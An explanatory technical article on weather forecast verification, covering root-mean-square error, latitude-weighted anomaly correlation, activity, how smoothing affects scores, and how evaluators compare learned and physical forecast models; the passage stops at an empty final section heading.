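# Measuring weather forecast skill: anomaly correlation, root-mean-square error and the choice of initial conditions

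## The forecasts, the reference data and the idea of skill

Weather forecast verification measures how closely forecasts match the weather that followed. For global models, which predict the whole atmosphere up to about two weeks ahead, meteorologists rely mainly on two scores. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of a forecast's error, in the units of the predicted quantity. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how well the pattern of unusually high and low values in the forecast matches the pattern that occurred. Weather centres have long used these scores to track their own progress. In the 2020s, the scores also became the main evidence for comparing models that solve the equations of physics with neural networks that learn from records of past weather.

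### From an initial condition to a forecast

Every forecast starts from an initial condition, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at each point of a three-dimensional grid at one moment. The model computes the state a little later from this estimate, then the state after that, and so on for ten days or more. The lead time is the interval between the start of the forecast and the moment it predicts. In a forecast that starts at 00 UTC (midnight at Greenwich) on 1 March, the prediction for 00 UTC on 6 March has a lead time of five days. Each forecast covers many lead times, and evaluators score each one separately.

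Observations alone cannot supply the initial condition. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave much of the grid unmeasured at any moment, and their instruments have errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) describes its usual remedy in *From observations to forecasts* (2026). It takes a short forecast from the previous cycle, which has a value at every grid point, and corrects it with the new observations. The result, called an analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at that moment and becomes the initial condition of the next forecast. ECMWF repeats this every six hours. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) note in *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark for learned weather models, that each operational cycle uses observations from three hours before to three hours after the analysis time.

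A physical model moves forward from the initial condition by solving the equations of fluid flow and thermodynamics. ECMWF's physical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It advances in short steps, 450 seconds each in the version that ECMWF contributed to a World Meteorological Organization project, which McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, describe. Clouds, radiation and other processes too fine for the grid enter through approximate formulas. Most papers on learned models take as their physical baseline the high-resolution single forecast from IFS, called HRES, with a grid spacing of about 9 km. Readers will go on meeting the name in evaluations of past years, but ECMWF (2026) dropped HRES as a separate product on 12 May 2026, because it duplicated the control forecast of the centre's ensemble. (An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different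 initial conditions; the control is the member that starts from the unaltered one.)

A learned model contains no such equations. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the network learns during training to advance the atmosphere from one archived analysis to the next. The step is often six hours. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast in six-hour steps therefore requires forty passes through the network, and an error in any pass carries over into all later ones.

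*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, a 2026 typology of such methods, points out that most learned models depend on training data that physical models helped to produce. They usually also depend on a physical system for their initial conditions. ECMWF prepared a large change to the IFS analysis for 2026. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues found that the centre's existing learned model made errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the new analysis. The new inputs no longer resembled the ones the model had learned from, so the team had to retrain it partly on the new analysis.

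As of late 2026, learned models are in routine use. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation as a single forecast on 25 February 2025 and as a 51-member ensemble on 1 July 2025. It upgraded both in May 2026. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, report that the German weather service has had its own model in full operational use since 2 March 2026. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* feeds hourly forecasts into Search and Maps. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 computes a 15-day forecast in about 60 seconds on one graphics processor, and Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, found it more accurate than ECMWF's physical ensemble. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that the learned models' ten-day forecasts were highly accurate by these scores but too smooth, with less small-scale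 variation than real weather has.

### Analyses and reanalyses as the reference

To score a forecast, an evaluator needs to know the actual weather at every grid point and lead time. The evaluator can use the analysis for the predicted time, but the forecasting centre upgrades its system about once or twice a year, so operational analyses from 2012 and 2022 come from different systems. A reanalysis removes this inconsistency by using one fixed system to analyse decades of observations again.

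ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, provides hourly data from 1940 to the present on a grid of about 31 km. It is produced with a 2016 version of IFS. Most learned models train on ERA5; FourCastNet 3, for instance, used the years 1980 to 2016. Rasp and colleagues also use ERA5 as the "ground truth" for scoring learned models. For IFS they use ECMWF's operational analyses instead, because an IFS forecast scored against ERA5 would already show an error at lead time zero.

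ERA5 is still an estimate, and for some quantities a rough one. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, give the example of Storm Egon, which crossed the English Channel in January 2017. Instruments recorded a maximum gust of 40.6 metres per second, compared with 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in its successor, ERA6, which has a 14 km grid. Rasp and colleagues also advise caution with ERA5 rainfall, which can differ greatly from rain gauge measurements. ECMWF expects to publish the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027, so ERA5 will remain the common reference for some time.

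Evaluators accept an estimate as the truth partly because the alternatives are also flawed. Station measurements, for example, contain errors too, and they cluster on land. Evaluators also follow a rule of thumb from the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international body of specialists, that they can ignore errors in the reference as long as these are much smaller than the errors they expect in the forecast. This condition generally holds for forecasts of large-scale patterns several days ahead, which are usually tested on Z500, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up. It often fails for forecasts a few hours ahead, because the forecast error may then be no larger than the uncertainty of the analysis.

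A second difficulty is that each analysis contains a short forecast from a particular model, and with it some of that model's systematic errors. A forecast from the same system shares those errors, so it looks better against its own centre's analysis than it should. For this reason, McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues scored every forecast against analyses from each of five centres. ERA5's 00 UTC analysis also uses observations made up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for the operational analysis. A forecast that starts from ERA5 therefore uses information that no forecaster would have had on the day.

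### Climatology, persistence and the meaning of skill

An error of 1 °C in tomorrow's temperature forecast would be good in Chicago in March but unremarkable in Singapore, where the temperature changes little from day to day. Accuracy depends on both the quality of the forecast and how hard the weather is to predict. Meteorologists therefore use "skill" to mean accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no meteorological ability to produce. The two standard references are climatology and persistence.

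Climatology is the average weather at a place, either over all dates or for a given day of the year. Used as a forecast, the day-of-year average predicts that 6 March will be like an average 6 March. The error of climatology is the same at every lead time because the prediction doesn't depend on the weather at the start of the forecast. Persistence predicts that the starting weather will continue. It does well over short intervals. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, calls it "a pretty good forecast most of the time" and notes that networks trained on ERA5 learn the same regularity. At long lead times, persistence does worse than climatology. Once the starting weather is unrelated to the weather on the target date, the two differ from the average independently, and the typical error of persistence is about 1.4 times (the square root of two) that of climatology.

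A skill score turns the comparison into a number. If *E* is the forecast's mean squared error and *E*<sub>ref</sub> that of the reference, the skill score is

1 − *E* / *E*<sub>ref</sub>

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has a score of 0, and there is no lower limit. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, stresses that the forecast and reference errors must come from the same set of cases. Otherwise, a model tested in an easy month could appear more skilful than one tested in a hard month. The choice of reference also matters, because a one-day forecast that easily beats climatology may barely beat persistence.

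### Error growth and the spread between start times

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that differ very slightly grow apart until they are no more alike than states from the same season of different years. No initial condition is exact, so even a perfect model would lose accuracy with lead time. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that useful forecasts of mid-latitude weather currently reach about 10 days and could at best reach about 15. Roughly half of the five-day gain would come from better models and the rest from better initial conditions.

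Learned models are also sensitive to the initial conditions, but less so to very small disturbances. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) added disturbances of different sizes to the initial conditions of physical and learned models. Larger disturbances grew similarly in both. Very small ones grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the physical models, which is the "butterfly effect" in its strict sense, but grew only slowly in the learned models. The team attributes the difference to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions, and thinks this omission also helps to explain why learned models forecast the large scales so well.

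How fast errors grow depends on the day's weather. A settled pattern may stay predictable for more than a week, while a developing storm in a poorly observed region can ruin a forecast in a few days. Meteorologists call a sudden, pronounced drop in accuracy a forecast "bust". In *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe*, Rodwell, Magnusson and colleagues (2012) tracked the six-day forecasts of five weather centres daily through spring 2011. ECMWF examined a bust over Europe from that April in a case study.

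Forecast busts have become rare but still occur. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, a 2026 study from ECMWF, defines a bust as a forecast whose ACC for Z500 is below 40% on day six. According to ECMWF guidance, an ACC of 50% corresponds to an error as large as that of climatology, so a bust from a model with realistic variability has a larger error than climatology. In daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, IFS had six busts over Europe, fourteen over North America and twelve over East Asia. A hybrid that steers IFS towards a machine-learning model's large-scale forecast had three, nine and five in the same regions. AIFS had slightly fewer than the hybrid, and the two did not always fail on the same dates.

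A model can beat its rival on some days and lose on others, often by far more than the difference between their long-run averages. A comparison on a handful of dates could therefore favor either one. Skill also varies with the season, enough that *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026) had to allow for it before classing a forecast as exceptional. So evaluators start each model from many initial conditions, preferably across a full year, and average the scores at each lead time.

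### Averages over related forecasts

An average over many forecasts is more informative when the forecasts are less alike. For example, thirty temperatures from different Januaries are a better guide to how cold January usually is in a town than temperatures from thirty consecutive days of one January, because a single cold spell can fill much of the month. The resemblance between values that lie close together in a time series is called autocorrelation.

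The scores of forecasts that start close together are correlated. Two forecasts that start twelve hours apart pass through largely the same highs and lows, and a situation that spoils one is likely to spoil the other, so the second adds less information to the average than a forecast from another month would. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues therefore spaced their start times three days apart, which gave them 122 forecasts for 2024. Bonev and colleagues scored FourCastNet 3 from start times twelve hours apart throughout 2020. Their 732 start times are six times as many, but they provide less than six times the evidence because both sets sample a single year of weather.

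A paper comparing forecast models usually plots each model's average score against lead time. Part of the gap between the curves may come from the particular weather in the test period rather than from the models. How much depends on the number of start times averaged, how far apart they were, and how much the scores vary from one to the next. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, a 2015 ECMWF memorandum, reports that with 60 forecasts, a difference in the five-day score had to exceed 1% to be statistically significant at the 95% level, while many useful changes to a forecasting system improved the score by less than 0.5%.

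## Computing the error and the anomaly correlation of one forecast

Model comparisons average the scores of single forecasts. Each score covers one variable, one start time and one lead time, such as Z500 five days ahead in the forecast that started at 00 UTC on 1 March. It reduces the difference between two maps, the forecast and the analysis for the same time, to one number. RMSE and ACC both average over grid points, and both need weights because some points represent much more of the Earth's surface than others.

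### Latitude weights and the root-mean-square error

Most global forecasts come on a grid of evenly spaced latitudes and longitudes. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google DeepMind's learned model of the same name, uses a typical grid with 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 points in each row. Neighbouring points in a row are about 28 km apart at the equator and 14 km apart at 60° latitude, and they almost coincide near the poles. A third of the rows lie poleward of 60°, but that zone covers only 13% of the Earth's surface. A plain average over the grid would therefore give weather in that zone about two and a half times the influence its area justifies.

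Weighting each point by the area around it corrects this. On an evenly spaced grid, the area is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, which falls from 1 at the equator to 0.5 at 60° and 0 at the poles. ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements*, which sets out the World Meteorological Organization's standard formulas, prescribes cosine weights for scores against analyses. In scores against observations, every observation has the same weight.

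The RMSE of one forecast is then

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>)² ]

where *n* is the number of grid points in the region (or on the globe), Σ stands for the sum over all of them, and *f*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>i</sub> are the forecast and analysed values at point *i*. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the cosine of the point's latitude divided by the average cosine of all *n* points, so the weights average 1.

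Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large errors a disproportionate influence, so one error of 4 °C counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 °C. The square root returns the result to the variable's units. For wind, the standard formula replaces the difference *f*<sub>i</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub> with the length of the difference between the forecast and analysed wind vectors, so that errors in both direction and speed count.

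### Centred and uncentred anomaly correlation

A correlation between the raw forecast and analysis maps would tell an evaluator very little. Almost any forecast is warm in the tropics and cold at the poles, and would score close to 1 on that basis alone. The ACC therefore compares anomalies, *f*′<sub>i</sub> = *f*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub> and *a*′<sub>i</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub>, where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the climatology at point *i*, usually for that day of the year. In its uncentred form,

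ACC = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *f*′<sub>i</sub> *a*′<sub>i</sub> / √[ Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *f*′<sub>i</sub>² × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *a*′<sub>i</sub>² ]

The numerator grows where the forecast and the analysis depart from climatology in the same direction, and shrinks where they depart in opposite directions. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. An ACC of 1 means the forecast anomalies have exactly the right pattern, although they may all be too large or too small by the same factor. At 0 the two patterns are unrelated, and at −1 the forecast anomalies have the opposite sign to the analysed ones.

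To compute the centred form, the evaluator first subtracts the region's area-weighted mean anomaly from each anomaly, separately for the forecast and the analysis, and then applies the same formula. The WMO standard prescribes this form and ECMWF uses it in its own verification, but Lam and colleagues used the uncentred form.

The centred and uncentred ACC treat a uniform error differently. Suppose the analysed anomalies at three points of equal area are −2, 0 and 2, and the forecast anomalies are −1, 1 and 3. The forecast is 1 too high everywhere, so its RMSE is 1. Its centred ACC is a perfect 1, because subtracting the mean removes the offset, but its uncentred ACC is 0.85. Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues (2013) point out in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* that the choice makes only a small difference for variables with little overall bias. Anyone comparing values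 from different papers should still check which form each paper used.

### A worked example with two grid points

On a grid with only two points, one at the equator and one at 60° latitude, the cosines of the latitudes are 1 and 0.5. Dividing each by their average, 0.75, gives weights of 1.33 and 0.67.

| | Equator | 60° latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Analysed anomaly | 2 | 4 |
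| Forecast anomaly | 1 | 7 |
| Error | −1 | 3 |

The error is the same whether it is computed from the full values or the anomalies, because the climatology cancels. The weighted mean of the squared errors is (1.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 9) / 2 = 3.67, and its square root, the RMSE, is 1.91. Without weights the RMSE would be 2.24, because the larger error is at the higher latitude, which has the smaller weight.

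For the uncentred ACC, the numerator is 1.33 × 1 × 2 + 0.67 × 7 × 4 = 21.33. The weighted sums of squares are 34 for the forecast and 16 for the analysis, so the denominator is √(34 × 16) = 23.32 and the ACC is 0.91. This is a high score for a forecast that nearly doubled the anomaly at 60° and halved the one at the equator. The centred ACC is exactly 1, but it is not meaningful with only two points. Subtracting the mean from each map leaves one value above zero and one below, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

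### How activity links the two scores

The ACC in the example is high because it does not depend on the overall size of the forecast anomalies. Meteorologists call that size activity. The forecast activity *A*<sub>f</sub> is the root-mean-square forecast anomaly, weighted as before, and the analysis activity *A*<sub>a</sub> is the same quantity for the analysed anomalies. In the example, *A*<sub>f</sub> is √17, or 4.12, and *A*<sub>a</sub> is √8, or 2.83.

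A short derivation connects activity to the two scores. The error at each point is *f*′<sub>i</sub> − *a*′<sub>i</sub>, and its square is *f*′<sub>i</sub>² + *a*′<sub>i</sub>² − 2*f*′<sub>i</sub>*a*′<sub>i</sub>. Take the weighted average of each term over the grid. The first two become *A*<sub>f</sub>² and *A*<sub>a</sub>². By the definition of the ACC, the average of *f*′<sub>i</sub>*a*′<sub>i</sub> equals *A*<sub>f</sub> × *A*<sub>a</sub> × ACC. Therefore

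RMSE² = *A*<sub>f</sub>² + *A*<sub>a</sub>² − 2 *A*<sub>f</sub> *A*<sub>a</sub> ACC

In the example, 17 + 8 − 21.33 = 3.67, which matches the squared RMSE above. Bonavita and Geer (2025) draw this relation as a triangle in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, with the climatology, the analysis and the forecast at its corners. Two sides are the activities, the third is the RMSE, and the ACC is the cosine of the angle at the climatology corner, so the identity is the law of cosines.

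The identity is exact for one forecast with the uncentred ACC. With the centred ACC, the activities become standard deviations of the anomalies, and the standard deviation of the error replaces the RMSE. Adding the square of the mean error to the square of this standard deviation gives the squared RMSE. The identity holds only approximately for scores averaged over many forecasts, although Bonavita and Geer found the match reasonably close for Z500.

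Thorpe and colleagues give typical values for ECMWF's six-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height north of the tropics in the early 2010s: an activity of 94 m, an RMSE of 53 m and an ACC of 83%. With this activity and RMSE, the identity gives an ACC of 84%. Near these values, the ACC rises by one percentage point if the RMSE falls by about 1.7 m or if the activity rises by about 2.9 m. The ACC can therefore improve because the weather was more anomalous, even if the errors did not shrink.

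ECMWF met this problem when the ACC of its forecasts stopped rising at the end of 2009 and stayed flat for three years, despite several upgrades that had done well in tests. Meanwhile, the RMSE largely continued to fall. Thorpe and colleagues found that activity had been unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011, when pressure was persistently high over the Arctic and low in the mid-latitudes. This had raised the ACC at the start of the period, which made later values look stagnant. Forecasts from an older system that ECMWF kept unchanged showed the same temporary rise, so upgrades could not have caused it. The team concluded that the pause in skill was probably not real.

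### The 0.5 and 0.6 thresholds

If the forecast is as active as the atmosphere, both activities equal a single value *A* and the identity simplifies to

RMSE = *A* √[2(1 − ACC)]

Climatology, used as a forecast, predicts an anomaly of zero everywhere, so its RMSE is *A*. The formula gives the same error when the ACC is 0.5, in line with ECMWF's guidance. At very long lead times the ACC approaches zero and the RMSE levels off at √2 × *A*, because the model still predicts highs and lows of normal strength, but in places unrelated to the real ones. Persistence has the same limit.

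A forecast beats climatology when its ACC exceeds *A*<sub>f</sub> / (2*A*<sub>a</sub>), which equals 0.5 only when the forecast and the atmosphere have the same activity. A model with 60% of the atmosphere's activity needs an ACC of only 0.3, so the 0.5 threshold is a poor test for a model that produces smooth maps.

Forecasters more often use a threshold of 0.6, which has no such derivation. Persson (2015), in *User guide to ECMWF forecast products*, describes it as an empirical limit on how far ahead forecasts have skill for the largest weather patterns. According to ECMWF's current guide for forecasters, the predicted positions of highs, lows and fronts stop being useful below it. Progress can be expressed as the number of days before the ACC falls to 0.6. ECMWF's *Verification statistics and evaluations* for 2001–2002 reported that, on annual average, the ACC stayed above 0.6 out to 7.5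 days in both hemispheres. The control forecast's ACC now typically falls to 0.6 around day eight or nine.

At equal activity, an ACC of 0.6 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.89 *A*, only 11% below the error of climatology. The 0.6 threshold comes from forecasters' experience with large-scale patterns, not from the mathematics, and there is little reason to expect the same threshold for rainfall or near-surface wind. Whether a forecast passes it also depends on the weather. Persson notes that the ACC can easily be low when the flow runs steadily from west to east and anomalies are small, and can be quite high when a stationary high-pressure system blocks that flow. The RMSE also tends to be low in steady westerly flow and high in blocked flow. Since a low RMSE is good and a low ACC is bad, the two scores can give conflicting impressions of the same forecasts.

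### Potential and actual skill

The ACC ignores errors in amplitude and the RMSE includes them. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, worked out how much skill these errors cost. They started from the skill score relative to climatology, which is 1 − RMSE² / *A*<sub>a</sub>². If the mean anomalies are zero, the identity turns this into

skill = ACC² − (ACC − *A*<sub>f</sub> / *A*<sub>a</sub>)²

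The squared ACC is the potential skill, the highest score obtainable by multiplying all the forecast's anomalies by a single factor. The bracket is the conditional bias. It is zero only when the ratio of forecast to analysis activity equals the ACC, so that the forecast departs from climatology just as far as its correlation with the analysis justifies. A forecast with an ACC of 0.6 and the same activity as the analysis has a potential skill of 0.36 but an actual skill of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

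The full decomposition also allows for means that are not zero. Let *r* be the centred ACC, *s*<sub>f</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> the standard deviations of the forecast and analysed anomalies over the region, and *m*<sub>f</sub> and *m*<sub>a</sub> their means. Then

skill = [ *r*² − (*r* − *s*<sub>f</sub>/*s*<sub>a</sub>)² − ((*m*<sub>f</sub> − *m*<sub>a</sub>)/*s*<sub>a</sub>)² + (*m*<sub>a</sub>/*s*<sub>a</sub>)² ] / [ 1 + (*m*<sub>a</sub>/*s*<sub>a</sub>)² ]

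The new term with a minus sign is the unconditional bias, the part of the error that is the same everywhere. The terms in *m*<sub>a</sub> account for how far the region as a whole was from its climatology at the time. For example, a warm spell over the whole region makes climatology a worse forecast, and so easier to beat.

In the two-point example, the centred ACC is 1, but the forecast contrast between the points is three times the observed one. The formula gives (1 − 4 − 0.125 + 8) / 9 = 0.54, the same as 1 − 3.67/8. Nearly all of the loss relative to a perfect forecast comes from the conditional bias.

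Murphy and Epstein applied the decomposition to a small set of forecasts, one to ten days ahead, from the American medium-range model of the time. After about four days the actual skill was well below the potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. They described the loss as a penalty for keeping weather features in the forecast when they could no longer be predicted. A forecaster can avoid the penalty by smoothing the forecast, which weakens or removes such features.

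### What smoothing does to the scores

The simplest kind of smoothing multiplies every forecast anomaly by the same factor. The ACC stays the same because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The RMSE is lowest when the factor makes the forecast activity equal to ACC × *A*<sub>a</sub>, where it equals *A*<sub>a</sub> √(1 − ACC²). With both activities at 1 and an ACC of 0.6, the original RMSE is 0.89. Multiplying the forecast anomalies by 0.6 lowers the RMSE by about 10%, to 0.80, although it adds no information about the weather.

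More selective smoothing can raise the ACC as well. Weather maps combine patterns of many sizes, and the smaller ones become unpredictable sooner. Suppose large scales account for 80% of the squared activity in both the forecast and the analysis, and small scales for the other 20%. If the large scales have a correlation of 0.75 and the small scales a correlation of zero, the overall ACC is again 0.6. The table gives the scores after different treatments of this forecast.

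| Treatment of the forecast | Activity | ACC | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| All anomalies multiplied by 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Small scales removed | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Small scales removed, large scales multiplied by 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

An ensemble mean has much the same effect as an explicit filter, because averaging keeps the features on which the members agree and largely cancels those that each member puts in a different place. ECMWF's ensemble mean therefore keeps an ACC above 0.6 until about day ten, a day or two longer than the control forecast. Bonavita and Geer found that the ensemble mean of Z500 had almost exactly the lowest error possible for its ACC.

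To tell a better forecast from a smoother one, they also propose splitting the RMSE into two errors whose squares add up to the squared RMSE. The information error, |*A*<sub>a</sub> − *A*<sub>f</sub> ACC|, measures how far the forecast falls short of (or overshoots) the real anomaly pattern. The noise error, *A*<sub>f</sub> √(1 − ACC²), measures how much of the forecast is unrelated to that pattern. In the table, removing the small scales reduces only the noise error and leaves the information error at 0.40. Multiplying the whole forecast anomaly by 0.6 increases the information error to 0.64, even though the RMSE falls.

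Tests of changes to IFS show how this split is useful. One change reduced unrealistically strong vertical mixing in the stratosphere. Winds became more variable, as they should have, but RMSE rose in some places outside the tropics, entirely because of the noise error. Another test added observations from a satellite microwave instrument. This lowered both kinds of error while activity hardly changed, which is better evidence of improvement than a lower RMSE alone.

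Multiplying by 0.6 changes the information error, even though the multiplication can be reversed and so destroys no information in the ordinary sense. Amplifying the anomalies can even reduce the information error to zero, but this adds much more noise. Bonavita and Geer think developers are unlikely to exploit this, but they recommend monitoring activity too.

Smoothing can be useful. Persson treats low activity as a defect in a model, which should produce weather as variable as the real atmosphere's, but as an advantage in a finished forecast for users who want the smallest likely error. Comparing two models is misleading when only one model's output has been smoothed.

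### Smoothing in learned models

Many learned models smooth their forecasts because of how they are trained. Training adjusts the network to minimise a measure of error called the loss, which for most early models was the mean squared error. Under this loss, a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place incurs a "double penalty", once where the storm is missing and again where it should not be. Forecasting a weaker storm reduces both penalties. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues write that training on this loss appears to give learned models a "significant but potentially superficial advantage" in RMSE. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) argues more generally that it is unfair to judge physical models by the loss that learned models were trained to minimise.

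In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) showed that the optimum derived above applies separately to each spatial scale. Squared error is lowest when the ratio of forecast to analysed amplitude equals the correlation at that scale. They then trained a coarser version of GraphCast and measured both quantities for temperature patterns about 400 km across. After an initial adjustment, the ratio stayed close to the correlation for the rest of training, which means the network had learned to weaken features roughly in proportion to their unpredictability.

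Lam and colleagues had already tested in their 2022 paper whether GraphCast's lead over HRES depended on such smoothing. They applied an optimal blur to both models' forecasts, using a filter that multiplies each spatial scale by the factor that minimises the squared error. Each model had its own filter for every variable, level and lead time. They fitted the filters to forecasts from 2017 and applied them to forecasts from 2018. GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time before blurring, and on 88.0% afterwards. The gap generally narrowed because HRES needed more blurring than GraphCast, whose forecasts were already blurred to some extent.

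The test is good evidence that smoothing alone did not put GraphCast ahead of HRES, though it did inflate the lead. The evidence is weaker for near-surface temperature. The filters treat every location alike, so they also blur the predictable contrasts along coasts and mountains, and HRES may have gained less from smoothing than it could have.

Bonavita and Geer later applied their own method to forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. For Z500, GraphCast's lead of about 12 hours over ECMWF's operational forecast also appeared in the information error. For temperature at two metres and other surface variables, ECMWF's forecast was as good or better by that measure. Bonavita and Geer attribute a significant part of GraphCast's lead in RMSE and ACC for these variables to its lower activity. But the information error itself penalises low activity, so the surface result doesn't prove that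 GraphCast would be less accurate if both models had equal activity.

Developers can also remove the incentive to smooth. The identity can take the form

RMSE² = (*A*<sub>f</sub> − *A*<sub>a</sub>)² + 2 *A*<sub>f</sub> *A*<sub>a</sub> (1 − ACC)

The last term penalises a poor correlation, but it shrinks when the forecast activity does. Subich and colleagues used this form at each spatial scale and replaced the product *A*<sub>f</sub> *A*<sub>a</sub> with the larger of *A*<sub>f</sub>² and *A*<sub>a</sub>², so that weakening the forecast no longer reduces the penalty. They retrained an existing version of GraphCast with the new loss, which took the equivalent of about 26 days on one graphics processor. The smallest patterns the model represented at realistic strength shrank from 1,250 km to 160 km, and its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds improved. By the identity,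 restoring the amplitude of a partly predictable scale without improving its correlation raises the RMSE, so a ranking by RMSE alone could place the more realistic version lower.

Other developers train the model to produce an ensemble of forecasts, which they score as a set. Bonev and colleagues did this with FourCastNet 3 and added a loss term for the distribution of variability across spatial scales. Its individual forecasts still had realistic small-scale variation 60 days ahead.

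Learned models thus differ considerably in how much they smooth their forecasts, and neither the RMSE nor the ACC measures this smoothing. *Learning to Advect* (2026), which introduces a learned model called PARADIS, therefore plots each model's activity against its ACC. The learned models Baguan and FuXi lost substantial activity after about day five for several variables. PARADIS stayed much closer to ERA5's activity over the same period, and its ACC was competitive.

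## Averaging scores and choosing the climatology

A published score for five-day forecasts of Z500 usually summarises dozens or hundreds of single-forecast scores. Evaluators combine these scores in different ways, subtract different climatologies when they compute the ACC, and express the gap between two models on different scales. These choices are all defensible, but they can change a reported number by more than the gap between two competing models.

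### The square root before or after averaging

One procedure computes an RMSE for each forecast and then averages these values, which gives an averaged RMSE. The other averages the squared errors of all the forecasts and takes a single square root at the end, which gives a pooled RMSE. Suppose a model's error is 20 m in a summer forecast and 65 m in a winter one. The averaged RMSE is (20 + 65) / 2 = 42.5 m, and the pooled RMSE is √[(20² + 65²) / 2] = 48.1 m. The two are related by

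pooled² = averaged² + *s*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the single-forecast RMSEs, here 22.5 m. The pooled value is therefore the larger one unless every forecast has the same error.

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), the predecessor of WeatherBench 2, takes the square root of each forecast's mean squared error and then averages the roots. The GraphCast paper follows WeatherBench for its headline scores, but for the filtered forecasts in its blurring test it averages the squared errors over all forecasts and then takes one root. WeatherBench 2 also takes one root at the end, in line with the WMO and ECMWF. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026), which introduces a learned ensemble model called Astra, does the same.

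Rasp and colleagues compared the two forms for WeatherBench 2 and found that the results differed by less than 2% on average. By the formula above, a 2% gap means that single-forecast RMSEs typically lie about 20% from their average. The gap is likely to be wider for a score over Europe or North America, because regional errors vary more than global ones, which combine winter in one hemisphere with summer in the other. Even a 2% gap is several times the improvement from many useful upgrades to a forecasting system.

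The pooled form gives winter more weight. In the example, the winter forecast supplies 91% of the summed squared errors but only 76% of the summed RMSEs. This can reverse a ranking. A second model with errors of 27 m in summer and 60 m in winter has a worse averaged RMSE than the first model (43.5 m against 42.5 m) but a better pooled RMSE (46.5 m against 48.1 m). Both rankings are valid, since the pooled form favours the model that avoids large errors while the averaged form treats a metre of error the same in any season.

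The averaged form makes significance testing easier. Each start time gives one RMSE per model, and the mean of the differences between two models equals the difference between their published scores. The GraphCast team tested these differences. A pooled RMSE is not a mean of single-forecast values, so the same test does not apply to it directly. An evaluator can instead test the difference in mean squared error, which always has the same sign as the difference in pooled RMSE, or recompute the final score from many resampled sets of start times, as Choi and Hong did. A team that stores the mean squared error of every forecast can report either form later.

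### Averaging anomaly correlations

The same choice arises for the ACC. In the 2020 WeatherBench paper, Rasp and colleagues pooled the forecasts, summing the products and squares of the anomalies over all forecasts and grid points before dividing once. WeatherBench 2, GraphCast and NVIDIA's original FourCastNet (2022), the forerunner of FourCastNet 3, compute an ACC for each forecast and average the results. The two WeatherBench papers made opposite choices for both RMSE and ACC.

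The next table shows two forecasts whose activity matches that of the analysis. The winter anomalies are twice as large as the summer ones.

| | Summer forecast | Winter forecast | Averaged | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity (m) | 50 | 100 | 75 | 79.1 |
| RMSE (m) | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| ACC | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Pooling weights each forecast by the product of its forecast and analysis activity, so the winter forecast counts four times as much as the summer one. If the winter forecast had an ACC of 0.60 and the summer forecast 0.90, the pooled value would be 0.66. An averaged ACC gives every start time equal weight, including those in quiet weather, when a small error can still produce a low ACC.

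The identity linking RMSE, activity and ACC is exact for many forecasts if all the quantities are pooled. In the table, the pooled ACC of 0.84 gives the correct RMSE, 79.1 × √[2(1 − 0.84)] = 44.7 m, whereas the averaged ACC of 0.75 gives 55.9 m. WeatherBench 2 pools RMSE but averages ACC, so activity can be recovered only approximately from its published scores.

For a significance test, the averaged ACC has the same advantage as the averaged RMSE.

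### One mean for all dates or one for each day

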